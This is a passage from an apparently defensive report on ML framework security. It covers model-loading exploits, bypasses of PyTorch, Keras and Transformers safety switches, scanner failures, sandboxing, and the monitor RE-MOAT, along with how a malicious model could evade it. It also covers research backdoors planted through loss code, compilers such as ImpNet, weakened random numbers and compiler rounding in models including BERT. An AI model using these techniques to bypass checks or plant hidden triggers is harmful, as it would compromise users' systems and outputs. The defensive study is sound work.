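The provider of a high-risk system has to comply with the AI Act, even if it didn't write the framework. Commercial suppliers of components have to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical help it needs. The Act exempts suppliers that publish their components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A company that builds a hiring system on PyTorch therefore can't use this rule to demand documents from PyTorch's maintainers. It will have to rely on public information, test the framework itself or pay somebody else to test it.

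### A certificate for last month's version

The main objection to audits and certificates is that they cover one version of software that keeps changing. ExecuTorch's auditors finished their review on 11 February 2026, but the final report is dated 25 June. PyTorch changes so quickly that an audit can be out of date before anyone reads it, and one new line of code can introduce a serious fault.

Part of an audit remains useful for later versions of the software. The ExecuTorch team can run the new fuzz tests and search rules on every future version, with far less effort than another nine-week review. These checks are well suited to the kinds of fault the auditors already know, but they are less useful for new kinds of fault or for parts of the code the auditors never examined.

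Safety engineers instead freeze the software at one version approved for a vehicle and reassess only what a later update affects. This works well for a small runtime, but the frozen version keeps its vulnerabilities. A manufacturer that supports a product for five years will see about 32 PyTorch releases at the current pace. To remove vulnerabilities, it has to either update to a newer release and repeat its checks or copy individual security fixes into the version it uses.

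Regulators mostly prefer to impose continuing duties on manufacturers. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must keep handling vulnerabilities after the sale, however often its product's libraries change. This suits frameworks better than a single inspection, but it works only if manufacturers look for faults in code they didn't write. The reporting duty won't make them look, because it begins when a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a fault. The duty to take care with components could have more effect, but it doesn't apply until December 2027, and authorities haven't yet shown how much testing of a free library they will expect.

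## Treating the framework as unsafe: model loading and isolation

Supporters of containment doubt that anyone can show that a framework is trustworthy, so they recommend running it as if an attacker already controlled it. Their doubt is reasonable, because fuzzers and auditors miss faults, proofs cover only a tiny part of the code, and outsiders can't read NVIDIA's libraries.

Containment also requires much less knowledge of the code, because a defender doesn't have to find the fault or work out whether somebody planted it. To steal data or take over the machine, malicious code has to read a file, start a program or contact a server, and the operating system can block these actions. A framework legitimately needs only a few kinds of access. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, needed only 27 rules to cover how PyTorch,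 Keras and TensorFlow normally interact with the computer when they load or run a model.

Developers could instead try to make the library itself safe, so that even a malicious file can't harm the user. Model loading is a good test of whether this works, because several projects have built safeguards for it and anyone can upload a model to a public site.

### What PyTorch and TensorFlow count as a vulnerability

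The frameworks' developers partly agree with the supporters of containment. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, shipped with version 2.6.0, states that models are programs and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. It advises users to run such models in a sandbox, and it doesn't accept the dangers covered by this advice as vulnerabilities in PyTorch.

The same applies to PyTorch's features for spreading work over several machines. These accept connections from anywhere, don't encrypt messages and run whatever work they receive, so anyone who can reach the machines over the network can run code on them. PyTorch's developers chose this design for speed and expect users to keep the machines on a private network. Attackers have exploited Ray, another library for distributed work, which makes a similar assumption.

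TensorFlow has more detailed rules. Its developers count a memory error in an operation as a security issue only if an attacker can exploit it through a benign, production-grade model. ExecuTorch's fault with the tensor of 2⁶² elements would not qualify, because only a malicious model would contain such a tensor. TensorFlow's developers also list the input formats they consider safe to accept from untrusted users, including PNG, GIF, WAV and CSV, and advise sandboxing for other formats. JPEG isn't on the list, so under these rules a service that accepts JPEG photos should use a sandbox.

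These rules are reasonable for developers with limited time, but they make the number of CVEs a poor measure of danger. A flaw that lets a malicious model take over a machine may never get a CVE, because the project considers it the user's responsibility.

PyTorch applies the same caution to its own test machines. The project assumes that an intruder could take one over, as researchers did in 2023, and avoids storing secrets where test jobs could reach them. It builds releases on temporary machines without cached files, which would have blocked the method used against Ultralytics. A person has to complete the upload, which may explain why PyTorch's wheels have no attestations.

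### Why loading a model can run code

PyTorch saves models with pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. To restore a calendar date, for example, the loader follows instructions to look up Python's date class and call it with a stored year, month and day. Pickle allows such calls because it has to rebuild almost any kind of object, including types that programmers define later.

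But whoever writes the file chooses which function the loader calls, and an attacker can choose one that runs commands on the computer. The loader calls it while opening the file, before the user does anything with the model. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, attributes pickle's well-known security problems to this mixing of code with data.

TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model as a graph of operations instead of using pickle, but some TensorFlow operations can read files or use the network. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, built models from such operations. One sent a private file to a remote server when the user ran the model, and another gave the attacker a way to log in. Neither needed a bug in TensorFlow, because the operations worked as designed.

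A safetensors file contains no instructions, only the numbers and a short description of each tensor, such as its name, type and shape, so the loader just has to copy the numbers into memory. PyTorch rates the format as the safest option and also the most restrictive. The numbers are useless without the code that defines the model's layers, and if users get that code from the same stranger who supplied the numbers, they face the same danger as before. For common types of model, they can use the code in Transformers instead.

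Many people still need files that contain more than numbers, so developers have added switches that are supposed to make loading them safe:

- `weights_only=True` in PyTorch still reads pickle files, but allows only tensors and simple values and refuses to import other code.
- `trust_remote_code=False` applies to Transformers and to Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. It blocks Python code that comes with a model on the Hugging Face Hub, the company's site for sharing models.
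- `safe_mode=True` in Keras blocks layers that contain arbitrary Python code.

### How the switches failed

Researchers have found ways to bypass all three switches. The table lists the faults in PyTorch, Transformers and Diffusers, with their severity on a scale of 0 to 10.

| Fault | Library | Switch | Severity | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch | `weights_only=True` | 9.3 | 2.6.0 |
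| CVE-2026-24747 | PyTorch | `weights_only=True` | 8.8 | 2.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | `trust_remote_code=False` | 7.8 | 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | `trust_remote_code=False` | 8.8 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers | `trust_remote_code=False` | 8.8 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers | `trust_remote_code=False` | 7.5 | 0.38.0 |

*CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, reports that an attacker could run code through PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even if the user had set `weights_only=True`. In OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, the person who found the fault notes that PyTorch's documentation treated this setting as safe, so people were using it to prevent this attack. When Digregorio and colleagues reproduced the fault, the attack took effect when the model ran, not when it loaded, so someone monitoring only the loading step would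 have missed it.

OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes the second PyTorch fault, which the security company Corgea lists as CVE-2026-24747. PyTorch's restricted loader didn't properly check some pickle instructions or detect when a file contained a different number of elements than it declared. A malicious file could therefore corrupt memory and possibly run code. The switch limits which functions a file can call, but it doesn't protect against errors in how the loader itself handles the file.

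In Transformers, the danger came from the configuration file, a plain text file of settings that comes with each model. Transformers copied these settings into its internal objects without checking which ones an outsider should be able to control. One setting selected the attention kernels, and an attacker could set it to their own repository on the Hub. Transformers then downloaded and ran Python code from that repository, even with `trust_remote_code=False`.

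Sources differ on which installations were at risk. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security, which found the fault, limits it in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* to versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that also had the optional kernels package. Pluto's range is more convincing because Pluto identifies the release that introduced the fault, on 29 August 2025. The fix came on 4 March 2026.

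SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* reports an estimated 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions during those six months. Far fewer machines must have been at risk, partly because many machines with Transformers didn't have the kernels package. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) notes that Transformers doesn't install the package by default but that it is common on GPU servers.

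Averlon's *CVE-2026-5241* describes another fault in Transformers 5.2.0, in the code for a model called LightGlue. The library read the value of `trust_remote_code` from the model's own configuration file, so an attacker could switch the protection off.

Diffusers loaded a model with two separate requests to the Hub and checked for custom code only after the first. The Hacker News reports that Zafran Labs, which found the three Diffusers faults, traced them all to this design, which allowed any code that appeared after the check to run. With CVE-2026-45804, an attacker could change the repository between the two requests. A safer design would download everything once and check the exact files that the program is about to run. The maintainers recommended that users who couldn't update immediately load models only from sources they had audited and look for unexpected Python files first.

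Projects don't always accept such reports. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a function for converting saved models that could run code hidden in a malicious model. The vendor rejected the report in November 2025, and Zero Day Initiative, which buys and publishes vulnerability reports, made it public a month later. The only advice it gave was to restrict use of the product.

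The switches are still worth using because they reduce the danger considerably. In a test on 80 malicious pickle models, discussed below, `weights_only=True` blocked every one. But users who load files from strangers shouldn't rely on a switch alone.

### Keras, Skops and misplaced confidence

In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested whether a safer file format is a better solution than a switch. They read the documentation of five popular frameworks and five sites for sharing models. Keras's safe mode and Skops, a library for saving models from scikit-learn, a popular library for traditional machine learning, were presented as secure and able to restore a complete model. The researchers then examined the source code of both by hand.

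They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in each, all of which let a malicious model run code. Before this, nobody had registered a CVE for Keras's safe mode.

Keras and Skops avoid pickle by describing the model in JSON, a plain text format. But the JSON file names the Python classes and functions to use, so the loader still has to check which names are safe, as it would with pickle. Keras's checks were too loose at first. After its developers restricted the names to trusted modules, the researchers found functions inside those modules that could turn safe mode off. They also found that Keras silently ignored `safe_mode=True` for models in an older format.

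Skops shows users a list of unfamiliar types to review before they load a model. Two of the faults let the list show a harmless name while the loader used something else. The third was in a feature that creates documentation for a model. If the file wasn't in the Skops format, this feature silently switched to a loader based on pickle.

Google's security team, which handles reports about Keras, told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code," it wrote. The Keras developers nevertheless fixed the fault with the older format in version 3.11.3. Users may therefore struggle to tell how much protection safe mode is supposed to provide.

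The Hugging Face Hub scans uploaded models, which could catch malicious files that the libraries miss. The researchers uploaded their attacks, with Hugging Face's permission, several weeks after the faults had become public. The Hub labelled two of the Skops attacks "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. It also labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" if they contained a certain type of layer. The Hacker News reported in December 2025 that one of these scanners, Picklescan, had three critical faults that let malicious PyTorch models through.

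The researchers also surveyed people who work with machine learning, without telling them that the study was about security. They showed four short programs to 53 people who had shared or loaded models and asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would feel running each one.

| Setting | Average comfort | People worried about malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 |
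| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 |

Safe mode blocks the simplest attacks, so some increase in comfort is justified. But only 8 of the 53 still worried about malicious code with safe mode on, and half of them were security specialists. 39 people said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site with scanners, such as the Hub. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and personal contacts, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general.

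A larger study of code suggests that developers often take little care. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that a security database had flagged. They found that 3,757 of them (22.1%) were used or mentioned in at least one project. In the recurring patterns they extracted from the code, they found no checks of where a model came from, and developers frequently bypassed the safety settings.

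A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious, though. The database includes models whose format could carry an attack, and Digregorio and colleagues showed that scanners also flag harmless ones. The study is therefore better evidence of careless loading than of actual attacks.

### Putting the framework in a box

If neither the switches nor the scanners are reliable, the remaining option is to limit what the framework can do after an attack succeeds. Suppose a company uses a PyTorch model to sort customers' photos. It could separate the framework from the rest of its system as follows:

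1. The company's main program receives the photo and passes it to a separate process that contains PyTorch. This process runs under an account that can read only the model and the photo, and can write only the answer. Malware that collects files from the home directory would find nothing there.
2. The company keeps passwords, cloud keys and access tokens out of that process. Underhill recommends storing no long-lived credentials on any machine that loads models. The malicious packages that stole such keys from developers would then have gained little.
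3. The company blocks all outgoing network traffic from the process. This has to include lookups of internet addresses, because the fake torchtriton package used them to send out stolen data.
4. A system-call filter blocks other actions that the process doesn't need, such as starting new programs. A system call is a request from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file or create a network connection.

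The company can isolate the framework in a container, which separates processes but shares the host's operating system, or in a virtual machine, which has its own. A virtual machine is harder to escape because the attacker has to get past a second layer, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly.

Each measure has gaps, so they work best together. Linux's standard system-call filter, seccomp, can block a type of call completely but can't easily distinguish one file from another. PyTorch needs to open its model file, so the filter must allow opening files in general, and the restricted account must stop the process from reading files it shouldn't.

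The company also has to set limits on memory and computing time. TensorFlow's developers warn that one model can exhaust a server's resources and bring it down, and they don't count this as a vulnerability.

### Monitoring a model while it loads and runs

Fixed limits on a process have to allow everything it may need at any point while it runs. Digregorio and colleagues set out to apply narrower rules by treating loading separately from inference (running a finished model on new inputs). While loading, for example, a framework has to read the model file but has little need for a network connection.

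Their tool, RE-MOAT, records every system call and translates it into an action, such as reading a particular file or starting a program. It compares each action with a list of what the framework normally does in that phase and reports any action not on the list. The researchers made the lists by running 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from the Hub, and checked each new action by hand. Each list has 4 to 21 entries. The researchers estimate that a specialist could add support for another framework in one or two working days.

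RE-MOAT detected all 31 attacks in a test based on published faults, the TensorFlow models of Zhu and colleagues, and a Keras fault that wasn't public at the time. None of its rules referred to a specific fault, so the approach should also detect some new attacks, which is an advantage over scanners that look for known patterns.

The researchers then had RE-MOAT load 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from the Hub. It flagged 23, about one in 3,400, and the researchers inspected these and found that all were malicious. RE-MOAT therefore raised no false alarms, but the test doesn't show how many malicious models it missed, because nobody inspected the other 77,951. The researchers had also excluded nearly 11,000 models that needed additional software to run.

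A third test compared RE-MOAT with other tools on 334 models from an earlier study. The researchers changed the labels of 21 models from malicious to harmless, mostly because those models only printed a message. The table shows the results with both sets of labels.

| Tool | What it does | False alarms, new labels | Missed, new labels | False alarms, earlier labels | Missed, earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
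| RE-MOAT | Compares actions with a list for each phase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.2% |
| ModelTracer | Looks for a few suspicious calls and commands | 0.4% | 28.8% | 0.4% | 47.5% |
| ModelScan | Searches files for known patterns | 12.7% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| PickleBall | Works out from a library's source what its models need | 26.5% | 0% | 20.5% | 0% |
| `weights_only=True` | Allows only tensors and simple values | 42.5% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |

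The new labels are defensible, since printing a message doesn't harm the computer. But they reduce RE-MOAT's miss rate from 26.2% to zero, and some users would want to know that a model runs unexpected code even if the code is harmless. It is also somewhat unfair to count rejections by `weights_only=True` as false alarms, because PyTorch designed the switch to reject files that contain more than a model's numbers.

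An attacker who knows about RE-MOAT could probably evade it. A malicious model might check whether someone is monitoring it, or wait for a particular input before doing anything suspicious. RE-MOAT has no defence against such tricks, although the researchers know of no malicious models that use them yet.

RE-MOAT also depends on the framework being trustworthy. It imports the framework before it starts monitoring, so that normal startup activity doesn't cause false alarms. It could therefore have missed the malware in the fake torchtriton package, which ran on import, and the later malware in LiteLLM and agent-framework, which ran as soon as Python started. Someone who distrusts the framework has to sandbox the whole process from the moment it starts.

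### GPUs, speed and shared hardware

Isolation is harder when the model runs on a GPU, because the sandboxed process has to communicate with the GPU's driver, part of which runs with full control over the machine. An attacker inside the sandbox may be able to escape by exploiting a fault in the driver. Blocking access to the driver would prevent this, but the model would then have to run on the much slower CPU.

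Sharing a GPU between customers adds another risk. TensorFlow's developers warn that one program may be able to infer another's data by measuring how the GPU behaves, and that hardware faults might let an attacker leave malicious code behind. They tell users to report such problems to the hardware's manufacturer. A company can avoid much of this risk by giving each customer a separate GPU, but it then pays for hardware that may be idle much of the time.

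The slowdown depends on the method. On a laptop, RE-MOAT took between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds to set up, and monitoring added up to about 3.2 seconds. That is acceptable for scanning a model once before use. For a live service, the researchers recommend monitoring inside the operating system to avoid repeatedly switching between programs. They ran the models only on a CPU, so they didn't measure the slowdown on a GPU server.

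Large training jobs are especially hard to isolate, because hundreds of machines may have to exchange data continuously. PyTorch's communication features don't check who is sending them work, so an attacker who controls one machine can easily reach the rest. The operator can isolate the whole group from outside systems, but that doesn't protect the machines in the group from one another.

### Wrong answers from inside the sandbox

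A sandbox can't stop a framework from giving wrong answers, because it has to let the framework return answers. Suppose a bank runs a model in a sandbox to score loan applications. A tampered kernel in the framework could lower certain applicants' scores without breaking any rule about files, programs or network connections, because it would read only the data it is supposed to read and return the result in the normal way.

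Monitoring system calls won't reveal the change either. Digregorio and colleagues note that matrix operations don't generate system calls, so RE-MOAT can't observe the arithmetic, and they exclude attacks on a model's predictions from their study. Accidental errors are equally hard to detect this way, and no sandbox would have caught the XLA fault that made Claude choose poor tokens.

A compromised framework could also hide confidential data in its answers. PyTorch therefore advises against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model, even in a sandbox. The bank would struggle to follow this advice because it can't score an application without the applicant's financial details. If it distrusts the framework too, it can keep the process from accessing its other records and have a second framework recalculate a sample of the scores. Recalculating won't help if both frameworks rely on the same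 tampered NVIDIA library.

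## Whether a deliberate backdoor in numerical code would be caught

An attacker who controls a framework's arithmetic could quietly change the models that the framework trains or runs, without stealing a file or crashing a program. The five approaches differ sharply on this threat. Signatures and rebuilds help only if somebody notices a malicious change in the public source code. Supporters of testing and proof doubt that reviewers would recognise such a change. Containment doesn't address wrong answers.

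Researchers have demonstrated four attacks of this kind. Three alter the training code, the compiler or the random-number generator. In the fourth, the framework is genuine and the attack is in the model.

### Training code that plants a backdoor

During training, a framework repeatedly calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and adjusts the model to reduce it. Changing the loss calculation therefore changes what the model learns. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by altering only the code for this calculation. The altered code also trains the model to return the attacker's answer whenever a trigger appears. It automatically balances this task with the model's original one, so the attacker never has to see the training data or the finished model.

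They tested the attack on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled photos in 1,000 categories. A model trained from scratch classified 65.3% of the test photos correctly with or without the backdoor. But when a photo contained a small pattern, the backdoored model labelled it "hen" 99% of the time. A single pixel also worked as a trigger in an already trained model, where the backdoor lowered ordinary accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.9%.

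With some triggers, the attacker doesn't have to alter the input. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91% accuracy, but it rated 98% of the reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive, including scathing ones. Another model counted the faces in a photo, but when the trigger was present, it instead identified four particular people, with 62% accuracy.

The three popular PyTorch-based libraries that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined, including Transformers, tested only the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contained), not its value. Manual code review was then the only defence against malicious code in such libraries. The attack suits a library like Transformers better than PyTorch's core because the altered code needs access to the model and its inputs, whereas PyTorch's standard loss functions receive only the predictions and the correct answers.

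### A compiler that adds a hidden rule

Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, modified TVM, an open-source deep-learning compiler, to add a hidden check to the models it compiled. If an input contains a secret pattern, the compiled model returns the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it works normally. The training data and the original model are clean, so inspecting them would not reveal the backdoor.

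The trigger worked every time on the image and text models in the study, and accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't change. In one example, a filter for harmful text passed a violent passage because the passage contained the trigger.

A tester is very unlikely to find the pattern by chance. The text trigger was one of 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns, and a search of Wikipedia found no match for it. Someone who already knew what kind of pattern to look for could try them all. The image trigger involved 300 yes-or-no choices, which gives

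2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

possibilities, far too many for any search.

Finding the check in the compiled model isn't much easier. When the researchers turned one infected text model back into readable code, the check made up about 600 lines of a 12,000-line function, in a program of tens of thousands of lines. They consider it impractical to detect the check at this stage unless the analyst already knows the details of the attack.

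Victims could receive such a backdoor in a model that someone else compiled or in a compiler they installed without checking. An attacker could also submit a useful component containing the backdoor to a legitimate compiler project. Source review could catch the backdoor only in the last case, where the malicious code is in the project's repository.

### Weakened random numbers

Frameworks use random numbers to set a model's initial values, shuffle its training data and add noise that protects private records. A pseudorandom number generator produces these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) write in *One RNG to Rule Them All* that an attacker who controls the generator could make a model unfair to certain groups or weaken its privacy protection enough to reconstruct training data. They also found choices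 that were insecure without any tampering, such as taking seeds from a fixed piece of text or the system clock.

The best-documented attack concerns safety certificates for models. Randomised smoothing is a method that estimates how much someone can alter an input before the model changes its answer. It adds random noise to the input thousands of times and counts how often the model gives its most common answer. If that happens with probability p, and every other result counts as a single alternative, the safe distance is

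R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the true p is 0.7. The safe distance is then 0.26. If tampered noise raises the measured p to 0.99, the formula gives 1.16, more than four times the correct value.

In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson caused errors of up to 81-fold by changing one bit in every 64 from a random number generator. The standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards institute, didn't detect the change at their default settings. The attack targeted NumPy's default generator. PyTorch uses a different one, Philox, so the result doesn't apply to it directly.

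Governments have tampered with random numbers before. Dahiya and colleagues recount how the US National Security Agency promoted a random number generator that researchers were already criticising by 2005. The security company RSA still made it the default in its cryptography library. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 confirmed that the agency had a programme to covertly weaken encryption standards.

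### A genuine compiler and a prepared model

The fourth attack exploits the small rounding differences that appear when a compiler rearranges arithmetic. For example, a compiler may replace (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 with 0.1x + 0.2, which is the same in exact arithmetic but can round differently. The attack needs no malicious code in the framework or the compiler.

These differences are normally harmless. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, compared three image models before and after compilation. The differences were less than one in a million and never changed a model's answer on 100 sample inputs. But the researchers also showed that an attacker can train a model to magnify the differences when a trigger is present. The trigger has no effect until the user compiles the model with an official, unmodified compiler, after which it controls the model's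 answer.

The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's answer.

| What they tested | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Six image models with torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime, each on a CPU and a GPU | 0.6–10.8% | 96.6–100% |
| One image model with TensorRT and with a compiler based on MLIR, a compiler toolkit | About 10.7% | 100% |
| Two text models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks each | 1–19% | 99% |

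For the image models, the rates before compilation are about chance level. The compiled and uncompiled versions gave the same answer on at least 99.9% of ordinary test images, so a developer who compared them on those images would have little reason for suspicion.

Chen and colleagues also ran four backdoor detectors, Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP, on the models before compilation. As expected, the scores were similar to those of clean models, because the backdoor wasn't active yet. Somebody who scans a downloaded model and then compiles it has therefore scanned it too early. The results don't show how the detectors would perform on the compiled versions. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor in three models but didn't remove it, reducing its success rate from about 100% to between 5% and 24%.

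The researchers then used torch.compile to compile 100 of the most popular models on the Hugging Face Hub. For 31 of them, they found image patterns that made the compiled model give a different answer from the original at least 80% of the time, even when the rest of the image was random. They call these patterns natural triggers, but the term makes the finding sound more alarming than it is. The search started from images adjusted so that the model's two highest scores were almost equal, which meant a tiny rounding difference could change which score was highest. The patterns were also fairly large. The result shows that compilation can change the answers of well-known models, but it isn't evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in them.

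### The xz backdoor

All four demonstrations come from laboratories. The closest real case is the backdoor in xz, a compression tool installed on most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping the project and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected servers.

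The instructions that activated the backdoor were only in the release archives, so a reviewer reading the repository would have seen little to question except some test files that looked damaged. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor when he investigated why remote logins on his test system were taking about half a second longer than usual. He published a warning on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release and before the backdoor had reached most stable Linux systems.

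A backdoor in numerical code may not cause a noticeable slowdown. The altered loss calculation slows training and uses more memory, but an attacker can reduce this overhead by interfering with only some of the training steps. Training time also varies so much with hardware and settings that most users don't know how long a run should take. In ImpNet, the effect on speed was negligible.

### What each method would detect

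The table applies each method to the four demonstrations. "After the source" means the attacker changed the build or the finished file and left the published source clean.

| Method | Altered loss code | Infected compiler | Weakened random numbers | Prepared model, genuine compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance | Only some changes made after the source | Only some changes made after the source | Only some changes made after the source | No |
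| Rebuilding | If made after the source | If made after the source | If made after the source | No |
| Fuzzing | If it checks loss values while the attack is active | Very unlikely | If it compares exact values | Very unlikely |
| Proof | If it covers the whole loss calculation | If it covers each compiled model | If the specification is sound | Not with current methods |
| Audit | If a reviewer understands the change | If the change is in the source | If a reviewer understands the change | Not by reading the framework |
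| Isolation | No | No | No | No |
| Recomputation | If it covers an affected training step | If the trigger is present | With the same seed | If the trigger is present and the second setup is unaffected |

If users checked the record, signed provenance would expose a file uploaded with a stolen token, but not a change made inside the pipeline or by a maintainer with real publishing rights.

Rebuilding would also catch a change inside the pipeline, but it would miss a change in the source or one added by a compiler that all the rebuilders share, as in Thompson's attack. Rebuilding the compiler doesn't check the models it compiles, so someone who downloads a compiled model would also have to recompile it with a clean copy of the same compiler.

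Neither method helps against the prepared model, because the compiler is the official one. A signature on the model would at most identify who made it.

### Testing for a trigger nobody knows

Fuzzers do best on the random-number generator. A generator's output is determined by its algorithm and seed, so a tester can compare it bit by bit with an independent implementation, with no need for a tolerance. One altered bit in 64 would show up almost immediately. This comparison is a much stronger test than checking whether the numbers look random. It works only if the fault is active during the test. The tester also has to check the later step that turns the raw bits into noise with the required distribution.

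RNGGuard, a more general tool by Prabhu and colleagues, finds the random functions in a library's source code and replaces insecure calls to them while the program runs. In their tests on PyTorch, enforcing fixed rules slowed the program moderately, and running statistical tests alongside the program slowed it considerably more.

A test of the loss could compare its value with a hand calculation instead of checking only its shape. That would catch a careless attacker, but malicious code can stay inactive until a model is nearly trained, so a short test on a new model could still pass.

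Backdoors that need a trigger are much harder to find. Metamorphic testing, which changes a model in ways that shouldn't affect its output and compares the results, is good at finding accidental compiler faults. Clifford and colleagues conclude that it would find no discrepancy in ImpNet, because the infected program behaves correctly until it receives the secret pattern. A fuzzer that measures coverage might reach the code that checks for the pattern, but it would still have to identify the check as malicious.

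### What a proof would have to cover

An attempt to prove that a model compiled with the ImpNet backdoor is equivalent to the original would fail, because the two give different answers when the trigger is present. Requiring such a proof is the strongest defence against an infected compiler, but it means doing translation validation on every compiled model, and no tool offers that for torch.compile or XLA.

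A proof could show that a random number generator's code follows the published algorithm exactly. The generator that the National Security Agency promoted would still pass such a check, because its suspected weakness was in the published design, so experts have to examine the specification as well as the code.

Chen and colleagues' attack is a more basic problem for proof. The compiler's rearrangement would pass a proof in exact arithmetic. A proof that the rounding difference always stays below one in a million might be correct, and the attack would still work, because the model magnifies the difference afterwards. Ruling out the attack would require proving that compilation never changes the finished model's answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that current compiler verification can't handle this and leave it to future work.

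Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a simpler check for training code. An expert inspects and signs the list of operations that should produce the loss, and the training program compares every step with that list. Their attack adds operations, so the steps would no longer match the list. The check assumes that the attacker controls only the loss code and can't alter the signed list or the program that makes the comparison. It also wouldn't detect a tampered kernel, because the names and order of the operations would stay the same.

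### Would a reviewer notice?

Source review is the main protection against a malicious maintainer or contributor, but it may not be very reliable. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a malicious branch that researchers had added to a model's design.

More reviewers would help. If each had an independent 37% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of five would notice is

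1 − 0.63⁵ ≈ 90%.

Real reviewers aren't independent, though. They have similar training and trust the same colleagues, and they may read a change less carefully if someone else has already approved it. The study also looked at model designs rather than framework code, and changes to framework code may be harder to understand. PyTorch has recently been accepting more than 50 commits a day, and few of them can have had five careful readers.

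Automated analysis of the source wouldn't make up for this. Clifford and colleagues note that ImpNet contains no memory error or other standard fault that an automated tool could find. Its only flaw is that it does something users don't want, so the researchers believe only a line-by-line review would expose it.

### Running the calculation twice

A user can check a result without understanding the code that produced it by recomputing it with an independent toolchain (a different framework, compiler and set of numerical libraries), preferably on different hardware. The comparison must allow for rounding differences, but no reasonable tolerance would hide a backdoor that changes "harmful" to "harmless".

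For a finished model, this works only on inputs that contain the trigger. Repeating every request roughly doubles the cost, so an operator might check a random 1%. If an attacker uses the trigger once, the chance of catching it is also 1%. After n uses, it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% for 100 uses and about 95% for 300. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against somebody who abuses a backdoor repeatedly, such as a spammer evading a filter. It is a poor defence against an attacker who needs to succeed only once, and for decisions that serious the operator should repeat every calculation.

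Training is cheaper to check than one might expect, because nobody has to repeat the whole run. The user saves the model, the data and the random choices for a few training steps, and recalculates the loss and the resulting adjustments elsewhere. In one version of their attack, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code interfered with only 10% of the steps. If a user checked 30 randomly chosen steps after the interference had begun, the chance of including at least one affected step would be

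1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

All 30 would be clean if the user checked only the start of training and the attack began later. The malicious code must also be unable to tell which steps the user will check.

Comparing a model's outputs from two toolchains exposes a backdoor only if the trigger affects them differently. Chen and colleagues prepared one model whose trigger worked 99.8% of the time with torch.compile on a GPU but no better than chance in five other combinations of compiler and hardware. A comparison with any of those five would have exposed the attack on inputs containing the trigger. But the trigger in another model, prepared for ONNX Runtime on a CPU, worked 100% of the time in every combination they tried, so two compiled versions of that model would give the same wrong answer. The safest comparison is with the uncompiled model, where the trigger had no effect.

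Running the second calculation on a CPU with open-source libraries also avoids relying on the same NVIDIA kernels twice, and it is fast enough for a sample of requests or a few training steps.

Clifford and colleagues considered two related defences against ImpNet. The first is to run the compiled model a second time with a little noise added to the input, which should destroy the trigger and change the answer. This doubles the computation, and a sturdier trigger could survive the noise. The second is to compile different layers of one model with different compilers, which they advise against because a single infected compiler could still do damage. That objection doesn't apply to running the whole model separately in two toolchains and comparing the answers, because an attacker would have to infect both in the same way.

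### Has it already happened?

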